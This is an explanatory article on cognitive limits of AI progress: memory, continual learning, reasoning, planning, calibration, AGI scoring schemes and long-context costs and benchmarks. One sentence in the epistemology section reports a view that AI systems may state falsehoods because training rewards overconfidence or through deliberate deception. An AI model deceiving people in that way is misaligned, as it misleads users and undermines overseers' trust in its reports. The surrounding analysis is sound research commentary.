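# Cognitive limits on AI progress: memory, reasoning, planning and knowledge

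## What is a cognitive limit on AI progress?

A cognitive limit on AI progress is a gap or weakness in AI systems' mental abilities that could slow the growth of their capabilities. The usual candidates are weaknesses in memory, learning from experience, multi-step reasoning, planning, and judging how much one knows. The term distinguishes these weaknesses from shortages of chips, electricity, training data or money, which can also slow AI. A company with unlimited money would still face a cognitive limit if nobody knew how to build the missing ability.

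Here, "mental" describes what a system can do, whether or not it has a mind. For example, a system remembers if what happened on Monday has the right effect on what it does on Friday, whatever goes on inside it.

### How language models learn and work

Most of the debate concerns large language models, programs that take in and produce text. They process text in tokens, which average roughly three quarters of an English word. A model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple, connected processing units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength.

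Developers set a model's weights through automated training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages. During pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, a language model predicts the next token throughout an enormous collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right token more likely. Post-training then adjusts the same weights for particular uses. One post-training method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, matters a good deal for cognitive limits. The model makes many attempts at problems whose results a program can check, as in mathematics and coding, and training strengthens the patterns of output that led to correct results.

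Once the model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, but the text in its context window, which is all the text it can take into account at one time, varies from one use to the next. That text can change the model's behaviour a great deal, an effect researchers call in-context learning. For example, a model given a list of a company's abbreviations will use them properly, but it will lose that ability in a new conversation without the list.

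Many recent models also write a chain of thought, intermediate text in which they work through a problem before answering. Writing it takes extra compute (processing power) when the model is used.

An agent is a model run in a loop: it takes an action, sees the result and decides what to do next. The software around the model is the harness, which supplies its tools, keeps its notes and manages what goes into the context window. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write this as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness" in *Agentic Large Language Models*. The distinction matters for limits because an agent can have, in some form, an ability that its model lacks. A model with fixed weights carries nothing over from one conversation to another, but an agent may if its harness saves notes to a file and puts them back into the context window.

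### Abilities, inputs and institutions

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), treats doubts about abilities such as memory and self-monitoring separately from doubts about inputs such as compute and data, and puts social, economic and institutional factors under their own heading. Cost is a clear example of an input limit. Bengio and colleagues put the computing bill for a leading training run at about $500 million in early 2026, with projections of $1–10 billion for the next generation. As an example of a social limit, they note that medical AI systems that match doctors' diagnoses in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and physician training, even though they already have the diagnostic ability.

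These limits affect one another, and more compute can sometimes make up for a weak ability. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) reports tests of six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with far more tokens than published tests usually allow. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, each attempt could use 10 million tokens instead of the usual 1 million. When the text of an attempt passed 130,000 tokens, the testing software replaced earlier parts with a summary that the model wrote, and a model could submit up to 999 answers to one problem. Scores kept rising well beyond the usual token budgets on FrontierMath (though the sample was only 12 problems), on the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. The extra tokens raised scores less on other tests.

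None of this changed the model's weights. Summaries made up for its limited memory, and repeated attempts made up for wrong first answers. But in half of these runs, the model received feedback from the harness on whether each answer was correct, which few employers could provide.

Memory involves a similar trade-off. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens* (2026) compared web-browsing agents that store workflows, skills or memories from earlier tasks with a plain agent that could take more steps. On WebArena, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for work on websites, the plain agent had the highest average success rate with all three underlying models. This result may overstate the plain agent's advantage, because a long memory probably helps little with separate web tasks.

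The gain from extra compute also depends on the model. *Claw-Eval* (2026) tested two models on 161 agent tasks at low, medium and high reasoning budgets. It scored them by Pass^3, by convention the share of tasks that an agent completes on all three tries. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 32.3% at the low budget to 55.9% at the high one, with nearly all of the gain between medium and high. GPT-5.4's score rose from 57.8% to 60.2%. Gemini used 4,342 output tokens per attempt to come close to the score GPT-5.4 reached with 2,381.

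A shortage of inputs can also cause a cognitive limit. Hobbs and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to bring the fastest progress where correct answers are easy to verify. Where checkable problems are scarce, the lack of data leaves an ability weak. That weakness is cognitive even though its cause is an input, and more of the same training may or may not fix it. *Understanding AI Trajectories* (Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, 2025) leaves open how much of the remaining improvement will need new research and how much will come from more compute. Cognitive limits can in turn reduce inputs, because companies may cut the spending that pays for the next training run if unreliable systems earn too little.

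### Three claims that sound alike

"AI can't do this" is an ambiguous sentence, and people who argue over it often have different claims in mind:

- No computer could ever do it.
- No system of the present design could do it, however large.
- Present systems do it badly.

A claim about every possible computer needs a proof, or at least an argument about the nature of computation. Alan Turing gave one such proof in 1936, when he showed that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. But nobody has shown that people can do this in general either, so Turing's result does not by itself show that people have an ability machines must lack. Failed tests provide little evidence for a claim about every possible computer, because the next program may work quite differently, while one genuine success would refute it.

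A claim that the present design has a limit needs less support than that, but more than people usually give. Anyone making it has to specify the design (a model alone, or a model with a harness that keeps notes), identify the part that causes the limit, and explain why more training or a better harness would not get round it. Fixed weights are the clearest example. If a model's weights never change after deployment, it follows without any experiment that the model cannot store new lessons in them. Only experiments can show whether an agent with good notes can do the job anyway. Repeated failure is some evidence of a limit if it persists through larger models, newer generations and generous budgets, but it does not identify the cause.

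People can easily blame a model's design for a failure too early. Bengio and colleagues recall that models abruptly got better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, though one might have expected slow improvement as the models grew. Anyone who had tested only the earlier prompts could have mistaken the failure for a permanent limit.

That leaves the more modest claim that present systems do something badly. A failed benchmark can support this claim directly if the fault lies with the system and not with the test. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions* (2026) includes a small example of how the two can be confused. In its experiment, 11 models received the same prompt twice, once with output capped at a deliberately tight 1,500 tokens and once at 8,000. Under the tight cap, 8 of the 11 ran out of room and returned invalid output. Under the larger cap,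 all 11 returned valid output. Researchers use the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between how a model performed on a test and how it could have performed with a better set-up.

Psychologists face the same problem with people, and they distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, the behaviour an observer sees. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates how the two can differ with a student who passes by cheating and another who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. The paper argues that researchers who study language models guard almost exclusively against the first kind of case, where good performance hides a lack of competence.

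There are reasons to doubt models' test scores. A model's training data may have included the test questions, which would inflate its score. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with ordering puzzles (Ann is taller than Bob, Bob is taller than Carl) in which changing the vocabulary changed the models' ranking, although the logic stayed the same. A model that could reliably reason about order would score about the same with either vocabulary.

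A single failed benchmark shows only that this model, with this harness, prompt and budget, did not do these tasks. If several current models fail under varied and generous conditions, it is reasonable to conclude that present systems are bad at that kind of task, but it is still hard to show that they cannot do it. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about dangerous abilities, where it would be very useful to be confident that a model cannot do something, but results still change with the prompt and the choice of test examples.

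### A new employee's first six months

Suppose a woman and an AI agent start the same job in an insurance company's claims office on the same day. The agent already knows more insurance law than she is likely to learn, but she has other advantages.

Suppose a customer calls an employee in March about something she told him in January. She remembers the conversation, but an AI agent doing her job would have only its context window and its notes. If the job's letters, files and conversations come to 5,000 words a day, then 125 working days produce 625,000 words, or about 830,000 tokens. The smallest context window among the models that McFadyen and colleagues tested held 200,000 tokens. An agent with that window would have to work from summaries and searches, and its answer to the customer would depend on whether they had found or kept the right line from January.

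Learning differs from remembering. After forty claims for water damage, the woman works faster and notices suspicious details that she could not have listed in advance. Lasting improvement of this kind after deployment, without the loss of earlier abilities, is called continual learning. The agent's weights do not change between January and June unless somebody retrains it, and retraining on new material can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses abilities it had before. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed experts about this sort of learning. Its *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025) lists two possible remedies, larger or better-used context windows and quick ways of adapting the weights, and reports that some of the experts thought human-level AI impossible without continual learning.

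In April a harder claim comes in. The policy covers storm damage but excludes flooding, and the water entered through a roof that the storm had torn open. To settle the claim, she has to work out which clause applies, what caused the damage, and whether there is an exception, and an early mistake carries through to every later step. This is multi-step reasoning, which the agent would attempt in its chain of thought.

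In May the woman has to plan, because her manager wants the whole office on a new claims form by the end of June. She divides up the work, then changes the order in the second week when she finds that the computer department has not replied. Researchers measure an agent's ability to carry through long work by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. A long time horizon is weaker evidence than it may appear that an agent could handle this office's work. Bengio and colleagues caution that the software tasks behind the best-known measurements leave out incomplete information and the need to coordinate with others, which make up most of what the woman is dealing with in May.

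Throughout these months, she also has to decide when to ask for help. She asks about nearly everything in her first week, but only about unusual cases by June. The other abilities depend on this one more than listing them separately suggests. If the agent misreads a rule in February, doesn't ask about it, and records the mistake in its notes as fact, it will rely on those notes and repeat the mistake in May.

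An agent with all of these abilities might still not get the job. Rereading six months of files for every claim could cost more than her salary, which would be an input limit. A regulator could also require a person to sign every refusal.

### What "epistemology" means here

In philosophy, epistemology is the study of knowledge and of what justifies a belief. Applied to AI systems, the word more practically means how a system acquires knowledge, judges its certainty and revises its beliefs. "Belief" is shorthand for information the system treats as true when it answers or acts.

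The agent in the claims office has some of this information in its weights from training and some in its context window, and it can look up more with its tools. These sources will sometimes disagree. The agent may have learned last year's limit on storm claims in training, while a memo in the context window gives a new one. It should normally go by the memo, unless the memo is out of date or forged. Revising a belief well means trusting each source as much as it deserves, which is harder than always preferring the latest text.

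Calibration is a measurable standard for certainty. It is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80 in 100 of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Hobbs and colleagues place calibration and the ability to pick out relevant information under metacognition, a system's ability to evaluate its own reasoning. They put knowledge, learning and memory in a separate category. Epistemology, as used here, includes parts of both.

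A missing ability is only one possible cause of confident errors. AISI notes that AI systems may also make false statements because their training rewards confident claims, or even because they are being deliberately deceptive. In each case, the claims manager would see only a wrong payment with no question beforehand. Changing what training rewards might fix an agent that merely sounds too sure, but it would do much less for one that cannot tell when it is guessing.

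## Which abilities are said to be holding AI back, and how are they scored?

Researchers have drawn up several lists, most since 2025, of abilities that AI systems lack. Some are based on interviews with experts, others on psychologists' theories of human intelligence. Nearly all include memory and learning, but they differ widely on which other abilities to include and how much weight to give each weakness.

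### Lists from experts and from the research literature

AISI interviewed experts inside and outside the institute, reviewed the literature and held a workshop, in order to find out what stands between current systems and AI that could automate most cognitive labour. Its summary describes six weaknesses, with evidence that would show progress on each:

- **Tasks whose results are hard to check**, such as strategic decisions that take years to play out. A sign of progress would be a win in a contest with human judges, such as an essay prize.
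- **Tasks that take people a long time.** Time horizons measure this.
- **Complex environments**, with other people and unexpected obstacles. The evidence comes from field trials, such as one in which a Claude model ran a vending machine and failed to make a profit.
- **Reliability.** Researchers can track false statements, and errors in long sequences of reasoning.
- **Adaptability**, or learning on the job. AISI would look for methods that let models adapt their own weights and that work outside laboratory demonstrations.
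- **Original insight.** Signs would include AI-generated hypotheses that hold up more often, and AI-written papers in leading journals.

(The summary speaks of eight limitations. In the abstract of the full report, Heitmann and colleagues instead count eight indicators of progress, and group the limitations under four headings.)

The list describes systems as of September 2025, and parts of it are out of date. For example, AISI cited a doubling time of about seven months for time horizons on software tasks, a rate at which systems could complete month-long tasks by 2030. METR, which makes these measurements, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026).

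AISI also warns that it mostly interviewed people who expect larger language models to be enough for human-level AI. This probably affected the list, because people who expect scaling to work tend to name weaknesses that scaling might fix. None of the six headings covers understanding how the physical world behaves, an ability that Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, thinks may need more fundamental advances.

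The OECD's AI Capability Indicators cover a wider range of abilities, including physical ones. They rate AI on nine: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation of objects; and robotic intelligence. Each has five levels, with human-equivalent ability at the top, and the OECD placed the systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on all nine. Its scenarios for 2030 use the same scale. The levels rank systems but don't measure how far apart they are. The step from 2 to 3 in vision may be much larger or smaller than the same step in language, so an average of the nine levels would mean little.

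Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, sort the research literature into five components with three gaps in each:

- **Persistent state:** memory across conversations, consistent revision of beliefs, and stable internal commitments.
- **Goals:** forming them, planning for them, and sticking to them.
- **Self-monitoring:** noticing errors, judging uncertainty, and declining to answer when the evidence is too thin.
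- **Dealing with an environment:** modelling it, using tools in it, and learning from its feedback.
- **Adaptation:** changing strategy, continual learning, and updating facts without disturbing others.

This list is a good guide to what researchers are working on, but weaker evidence of what current systems can't do. Akinrele and colleagues wrote a narrative survey, and their table summarising the fifteen gaps gives no scores, so a reader can't tell from it whether a gap is severe or nearly closed. Some of the gaps may also be deliberate design choices. For example, a model without goals of its own is deficient by this list, but an insurance company would probably prefer such a model for handling claims.

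### Scoring a model like a person

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures the gaps in AI's abilities on a scale taken from human intelligence testing. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking.

The list of abilities is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most modern IQ tests follow. The theory rests on factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who are good at one kind of puzzle are usually good at another, the two probably draw on a common ability. More than a century of such studies produced a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

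Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten broad abilities from the theory and gave each of them 10 points, so that a system with full marks would score 100%. They published scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025):

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
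| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The zero for long-term memory storage attracted the most attention. A tester might ask how yesterday's draft of a novel ended, or for an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day. Neither model earned a point for associations, the gist of a story, or exact recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call this perhaps the most significant bottleneck. Adam Khoja, one of their co-authors, goes further. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, he and Hiscott (2025) argue that it is the only gap that needs a breakthrough, and that ordinary research and engineering will probably close the others.

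These scores are now old. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) uses the original figures. Developers have released several stronger models since GPT-5, so 57% is not a reliable estimate of AI's current abilities.

Both models also came from one company, so the profile may not apply to AI in general. For example, GPT-5 earned none of the 4 points for avoiding invented answers, but this weakness was partly specific to GPT-5. Khoja and Hiscott report that it gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, while Anthropic's Claude models did so far less often.

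Google DeepMind published a rival framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, in March 2026. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning. They add two that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition. They propose giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then reporting the percentage of those people each system outperforms on each faculty. These percentages have a clearer meaning than points, but so far the researchers have drawn profiles only for hypothetical systems.

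The main obstacle to scoring these abilities is a shortage of good tests. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), which announces the framework, lists five abilities for which the shortage is worst (learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition) and announces $200,000 in prizes for new tests. Learning and metacognition, along with planning, are also among the abilities that people most often say are holding AI back.

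### Where the lists agree and differ

| Ability | AISI | OECD indicators | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | Akinrele and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering and learning after deployment | Adaptability | Knowledge, learning and memory | Long-term memory storage, 10 points | Learning; memory | Persistent memory; continual learning |
| Reasoning | No heading of its own | Problem solving | On-the-spot reasoning, 10 points | Reasoning; problem solving | No heading of its own |
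| Planning and long tasks | Tasks that take people a long time | No item of its own | Planning, 1 point | Part of executive functions | Planning; goal persistence |
| Knowing what one knows | Part of reliability | Metacognition and critical thinking | Avoiding invented answers, 4 points | Metacognition | Three of the fifteen gaps |
| Dealing with people | Part of complex environments | Social interaction | Theory of mind, 2 points | Social cognition | No heading of its own |
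| Seeing and hearing | No heading | Vision | Two abilities, 20 points | Perception | No heading of its own |
| Original ideas | Original insight | Creativity | Only as fluency in producing ideas | Discussed, but not one of the ten | No heading of its own |
| Physical skill | Outside its scope | Manipulation; robotic intelligence | Excluded | Part of generation | No heading of its own |

All five lists include memory, learning and some form of self-monitoring. This agreement is weaker evidence than five independent findings would be, because Hendrycks and Burnell both start from human psychology, Burnell and colleagues cite Hendrycks, and experts who give interviews read the same papers as everyone else in the field.

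Sources differ more in how much weight they give each ability than in which abilities they include. AISI gives long tasks their own heading, while Hendrycks and colleagues give planning 1 point in 100, the same as for drawing circles quickly with a mouse. A system could therefore score close to 100 while being unable to organise a week's work. They say the score measures basic mental abilities and doesn't directly predict which jobs AI will automate, but people often quote the total as if it did.

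The lists also differ on whether tools count. Suppose the claims agent answers a customer in March by searching its notes for a phone call from January. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and measure only how well it keeps track of information. Hendrycks and colleagues would call this a "capability contortion", a strength used to cover for a weakness. They argue that long context windows are a costly and inefficient substitute for memory and fail at work that builds up over days or weeks.

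I think both approaches are useful for different questions, though they can give the same agent very different scores. An employer wants to know whether the customer gets the right answer, but predicting whether the agent will still manage after two years requires knowing how it found that answer.

### Adding the scores together

A single total also requires a rule for combining the scores, and different rules can give very different totals. If a system scores 90% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth, its arithmetic mean (the sum of the scores divided by ten) is 81%, but its geometric mean (the tenth root of their product) is 0%.

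The arithmetic mean treats strength in one ability as making up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues use it, but warn that a system could score 90% overall with zero for long-term memory storage, and would then have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, rescored the two models with a family of averages that runs from lenient to strict:

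$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on ability $i$, $n$ is the number of abilities, and $p$ sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At $p=1$ the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As $p$ approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, at $p=-1$ it gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter still, and as $p$ falls without limit only the lowest score counts. Fourati then averages the results over the range from −1 to 1:

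$$\text{Coherence score} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p\,dp$$

On this measure, GPT-4's score drops from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's drops from 58% to 24%. Fourati uses 58% as GPT-5's arithmetic mean, one point above the current figure of 57%.

The rescoring makes a fair point about uneven profiles, but its exact numbers deserve little trust. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks. He therefore reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, when strictly it is 0. A replacement a hundred times smaller would have given about 10%. If the zeros were left in, the result would be 0 for every value of $p$ from 0 down. Those values make up half the range, so no system with even one zero could score above 50%.

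Stricter averages are also very sensitive to small changes in scores near zero. If the system with nine scores of 90% improves from 0% to 1% on its worst ability, its arithmetic mean rises by a tenth of a point, while its geometric mean jumps from 0% to 57%. Few tests are precise enough to distinguish reliably between 0% and 1%.

Fourati offers some outside support for GPT-5's score of 24% rather than 58%. Two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, and 24% is closer to those results. But percentages on different tests don't share a scale, and puzzles solved in one session can't show that poor long-term memory is holding the model back.

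The right average depends on the job, so choosing one requires evidence about that job. If the job needs every ability and none can replace another, the weakest ability limits performance. If good notes can largely replace memory, a lenient average is more accurate.

### Do human categories fit machines?

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll categories describe how test scores vary among people. A psychologist can learn something about a person's reasoning from a vocabulary test because people who do well at one tend to do well at the other. These abilities may not go together in the same way in language models, which learn by a different process and from far more text. People who can do calculus can normally also remember this morning's conversation, but GPT-5 scored 10 out of 10 for mathematics and 0 for storing new memories. A good result on one test therefore supports fewer conclusions about a model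 than about a person.

How abilities are divided into categories can also change the score. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* refers to a standard list of 16 broad human abilities, of which Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. That list combines long-term storage and retrieval in one entry, while Hendrycks and colleagues score them separately. Merging them would give GPT-5 a score of 20% for the combined ability. With no improvement in the model's memory, its arithmetic mean over nine abilities would be 61%, and its geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 54%.

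Other researchers have started from the same theory but chosen different abilities. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes cognitive domains for quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning, and puts sensory and motor ability in a separate group. It has no domain for long-term memory, so GPT-5's best-known weakness would not affect the model's score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses competing definitions of AGI, sensibly argues that psychologists developed the human theory long before the debate about AI, which protects it from suspicion of bias, but that the adapted tests and the weights are recent choices that need their own defence.

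Burnell and colleagues accept that some parts of human thinking may not matter for machines, and that machines probably have abilities people lack. They give the example of text, which people take in through their eyes or fingers and a language model receives directly as tokens. This makes some reading tasks easier for the model and spelling harder. The researchers also avoid dividing memory into short-term and long-term, because that division reflects how human brains work.

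There is still a good argument for using human categories as a checklist. People designed most jobs around human abilities, so an AI system that takes over a job will need some way to remember, plan and notice its mistakes. The categories help identify which abilities are missing, but are much less reliable for explaining why, or for predicting whether one repair would fix several weaknesses.

Models' low scores on visual puzzles can be mistaken for an inability to reason when much of the trouble is in seeing the puzzle. Models do worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. But Khoja and Hiscott report that the leading models score 15 to 40 points higher when they receive the same problems as text, enough to beat most people. An engineer also found that enlarging ARC-AGI puzzles, without changing their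 logic, sharply lowered models' scores.

### When a failed test counts

Contamination, when the training data includes test questions or close copies of them, raises a model's score, while an elicitation gap lowers it. Both can affect the same benchmark, so a middling score may be the result of the two offsetting each other.

Testers usually guard against contamination by keeping the questions private. If the questions are already public, testers can reword them or write new ones of the same kind and see whether the score drops. Burnell and colleagues think existing benchmarks are inadequate partly because so many good ones are fully public. Publishing a task that models fail also makes it harder to tell when the limit has disappeared, because examples of the task may enter the next round of training, and a later success may show only that the models were trained on similar examples.

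Elicitation is harder to deal with, because nobody can try every set-up. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, which automatically sets how long the model reasons. That is a reasonable test of what an ordinary user gets, but it may not show the model's best performance.

Suppose the claims agent learns in January that a customer has moved, and in March it sends her letter to the old address. The manager concludes that AI can't remember. Before accepting that, someone would have to check several things:

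- **The record.** If nobody saved the January message where the agent could reach it, a person with the same files would have made the same mistake. This is why human comparisons need the same instructions and tools.
- **The harness.** The software may have cut the new address out of a summary. Better notes might solve the problem without any change to the model.
- **Another ability.** The agent may have had the message but misread a scanned form, which would be a failure of vision.
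- **Instructions and training.** If its rules say to use the address on the policy, the agent may have remembered the move and followed the rules. What a system tends to do is a different question from what it can do.
- **Chance.** The same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Even ten failures in ten independent attempts are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate of about 26%.

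If a failure persists after these checks and other current models share it, it is good evidence of a real weakness. Contamination does little to weaken that evidence, because having seen the answers should have helped the model succeed.

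## How much can a model keep in mind and look up?

An agent can store information in two places without retraining: its context window and an external memory that the harness keeps, such as a folder of notes or a database of old messages.

Context windows are now large. In the claims office, six months of letters, files and conversations came to about 830,000 tokens. *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in the software directory TrustList, gives the window of the model OpenAI released in November 2026 as 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input. The agent's whole record would fit, but it would exceed the input limit about three weeks later. How models process long texts determines whether the company could afford to have the model read it all and whether the model would find the right line.

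### How attention works, and what it costs

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks built around a step called attention, in which the processing of one token draws on the tokens before it. The model represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. In each layer, it then does the following:

1. It multiplies each token's vector by three tables of weights, which gives three shorter vectors called the query, the key and the value.
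2. It compares the token's query with the key of every token up to that point, by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. A high total means a close match.
3. It converts these totals into shares that add up to 1. The function that does this, softmax, gives most of the total to the closest matches.
4. It multiplies each value by its share and adds them up. The result goes into the token's vector for the next layer.

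In symbols, token $i$ receives

$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_{m\le i} e^{\,q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d}}$$

where $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the queries, keys and values, $a_{ij}$ is the share that token $j$ gets, and $d$ is the number of entries in a key. In "The policy excludes flooding, but it covers storms", the query for "it" might closely match the key for "policy", so information about the policy would flow into the vector for "it". Each layer has several heads, which carry out these steps side by side with different weights and can pick up different relationships.

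Long texts take a lot of computation because attention compares every token with every earlier one. Each head in each layer makes about half a million comparisons for a text of 1,000 tokens and about 500 billion for a text of a million. The rest of the network's computation grows only in proportion to length, so attention accounts for little of the total for a short text and most of it for a very long one.

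Memory is a further expense. A model writes one token at a time, and each new token needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. To avoid computing them again, the system stores them in what engineers call the key-value cache. Its size per token is

$$2\times\text{layers}\times\text{key-value heads}\times\text{head dimension}\times\text{bytes per number}$$

The 2 counts the key and the value stored for each token. For a model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number, this gives 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB per token. A million tokens therefore need about 330 GB. For comparison, 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each take 140 GB. Many users can share one copy of the weights, but each long conversation needs its own cache, and the chips have to read through that cache to generate each new token.

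Engineers have found several ways to reduce the memory and computation that long texts require. The 8 key-value heads in the example already reflect one of them, since such a model might have 64 query heads that share 8 sets of keys and values. With 64 sets, the cache for a million tokens would take up 2.6 TB. Another method, sparse attention, compares each token with only some of the earlier ones and may miss a relevant one. Companies now compete on this kind of efficiency. *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents* (Dotson, 2026) covers one such company, Subquadratic, whose name refers to computation that grows more slowly than the square of the text's length.

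Prices give a rough idea of how much cost still limits the use of long contexts. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens, or $0.40 if the text is already in the provider's cache. According to TrustList, both rates double for requests of more than 272,000 tokens. At the doubled rates, reading the claims agent's 830,000 tokens without the cache would cost about $13, and rereading them from the cache would cost about 66 cents. But an agent rereads its context at every step. If it took 100 steps per claim and handled ten claims a day, rereading alone would cost about $660 a day.

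Prices also depend on business decisions. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic charges its standard rate across the whole million-token window of Claude Fable 5.2, and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. The same rereading would cost about $170 a day with that model.

### The advertised window and the usable one

A model that accepts a million tokens may still make poor use of them. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, give three reasons. Models get little training on tokens that are very far apart, and the signals that mark each token's position become less informative over long distances. Irrelevant tokens also draw attention away from relevant ones, a problem the paper calls softmax crowding.

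The attention formula shows how crowding works. Suppose the one relevant token in a text scores $m$ points higher than each of $n$ irrelevant tokens. Its share of the attention is

$$\frac{e^{m}}{e^{m}+n}$$

With a 10-point lead in attention score, the relevant token gets 96% of the attention among 1,000 irrelevant tokens, but only 2% among a million. To keep half the attention, its lead must equal the natural logarithm of the number of irrelevant tokens, which is 6.9 for a thousand and 13.8 for a million.

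Mohsin and colleagues' claim that scaling cannot remove these barriers seems too strong, at least for crowding. The lead has to double when the text becomes a thousand times longer, but the formula doesn't prevent training from producing a bigger lead. Recent test results suggest that training has done so, at least for finding information in the text.

### From one planted sentence to scattered evidence

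The first popular test of long contexts was the needle in a haystack, in which testers hide one sentence in a long text and ask the model about it. *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on reading long texts, notes that leading models' near-perfect scores gave the false impression that the problem of long contexts was solved. The test is easy for attention because the question usually shares words with the hidden sentence and with nothing else in the text.

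RULER (2024) made the task harder with several planted facts, chains of linked facts, and questions about which words were most common. Its main finding, as Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) recall in *Beyond Context Length*, was that most models' effective context rarely exceeded half the advertised length. That finding is now out of date, since *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes RULER as largely saturated for frontier models, meaning they score too close to the maximum to be told apart.

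NoLiMa, from 2025, removed the words shared by the question and the planted sentence. For example, the planted sentence might be about a character who lives next to the Semper Opera House, while the question is which character has been to Dresden. To find the sentence, the model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden.

MRCR is hard because a long conversation contains several almost identical requests, such as eight for a poem on the same subject, and the model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, reports scores for the version with eight such requests. On conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5%. On conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens, the two models scored 96.3% and 73.8% respectively.

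GraphWalks fills the context with a list of links between points and tests whether the model can follow them, for example to find every point a certain number of steps from a given one. Google reported a score of 95.2% for Gemini 4 Neon at 256,000 to a million tokens, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*. This is Google's own figure on an artificial task, but it makes it hard to argue that current models can use only half of their windows.

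Real documents often require the harder task of combining many pieces of evidence. A claims manager might want to know how many of last year's storm claims involved a second inspection. No single sentence contains the answer, and missing one file makes the total wrong.

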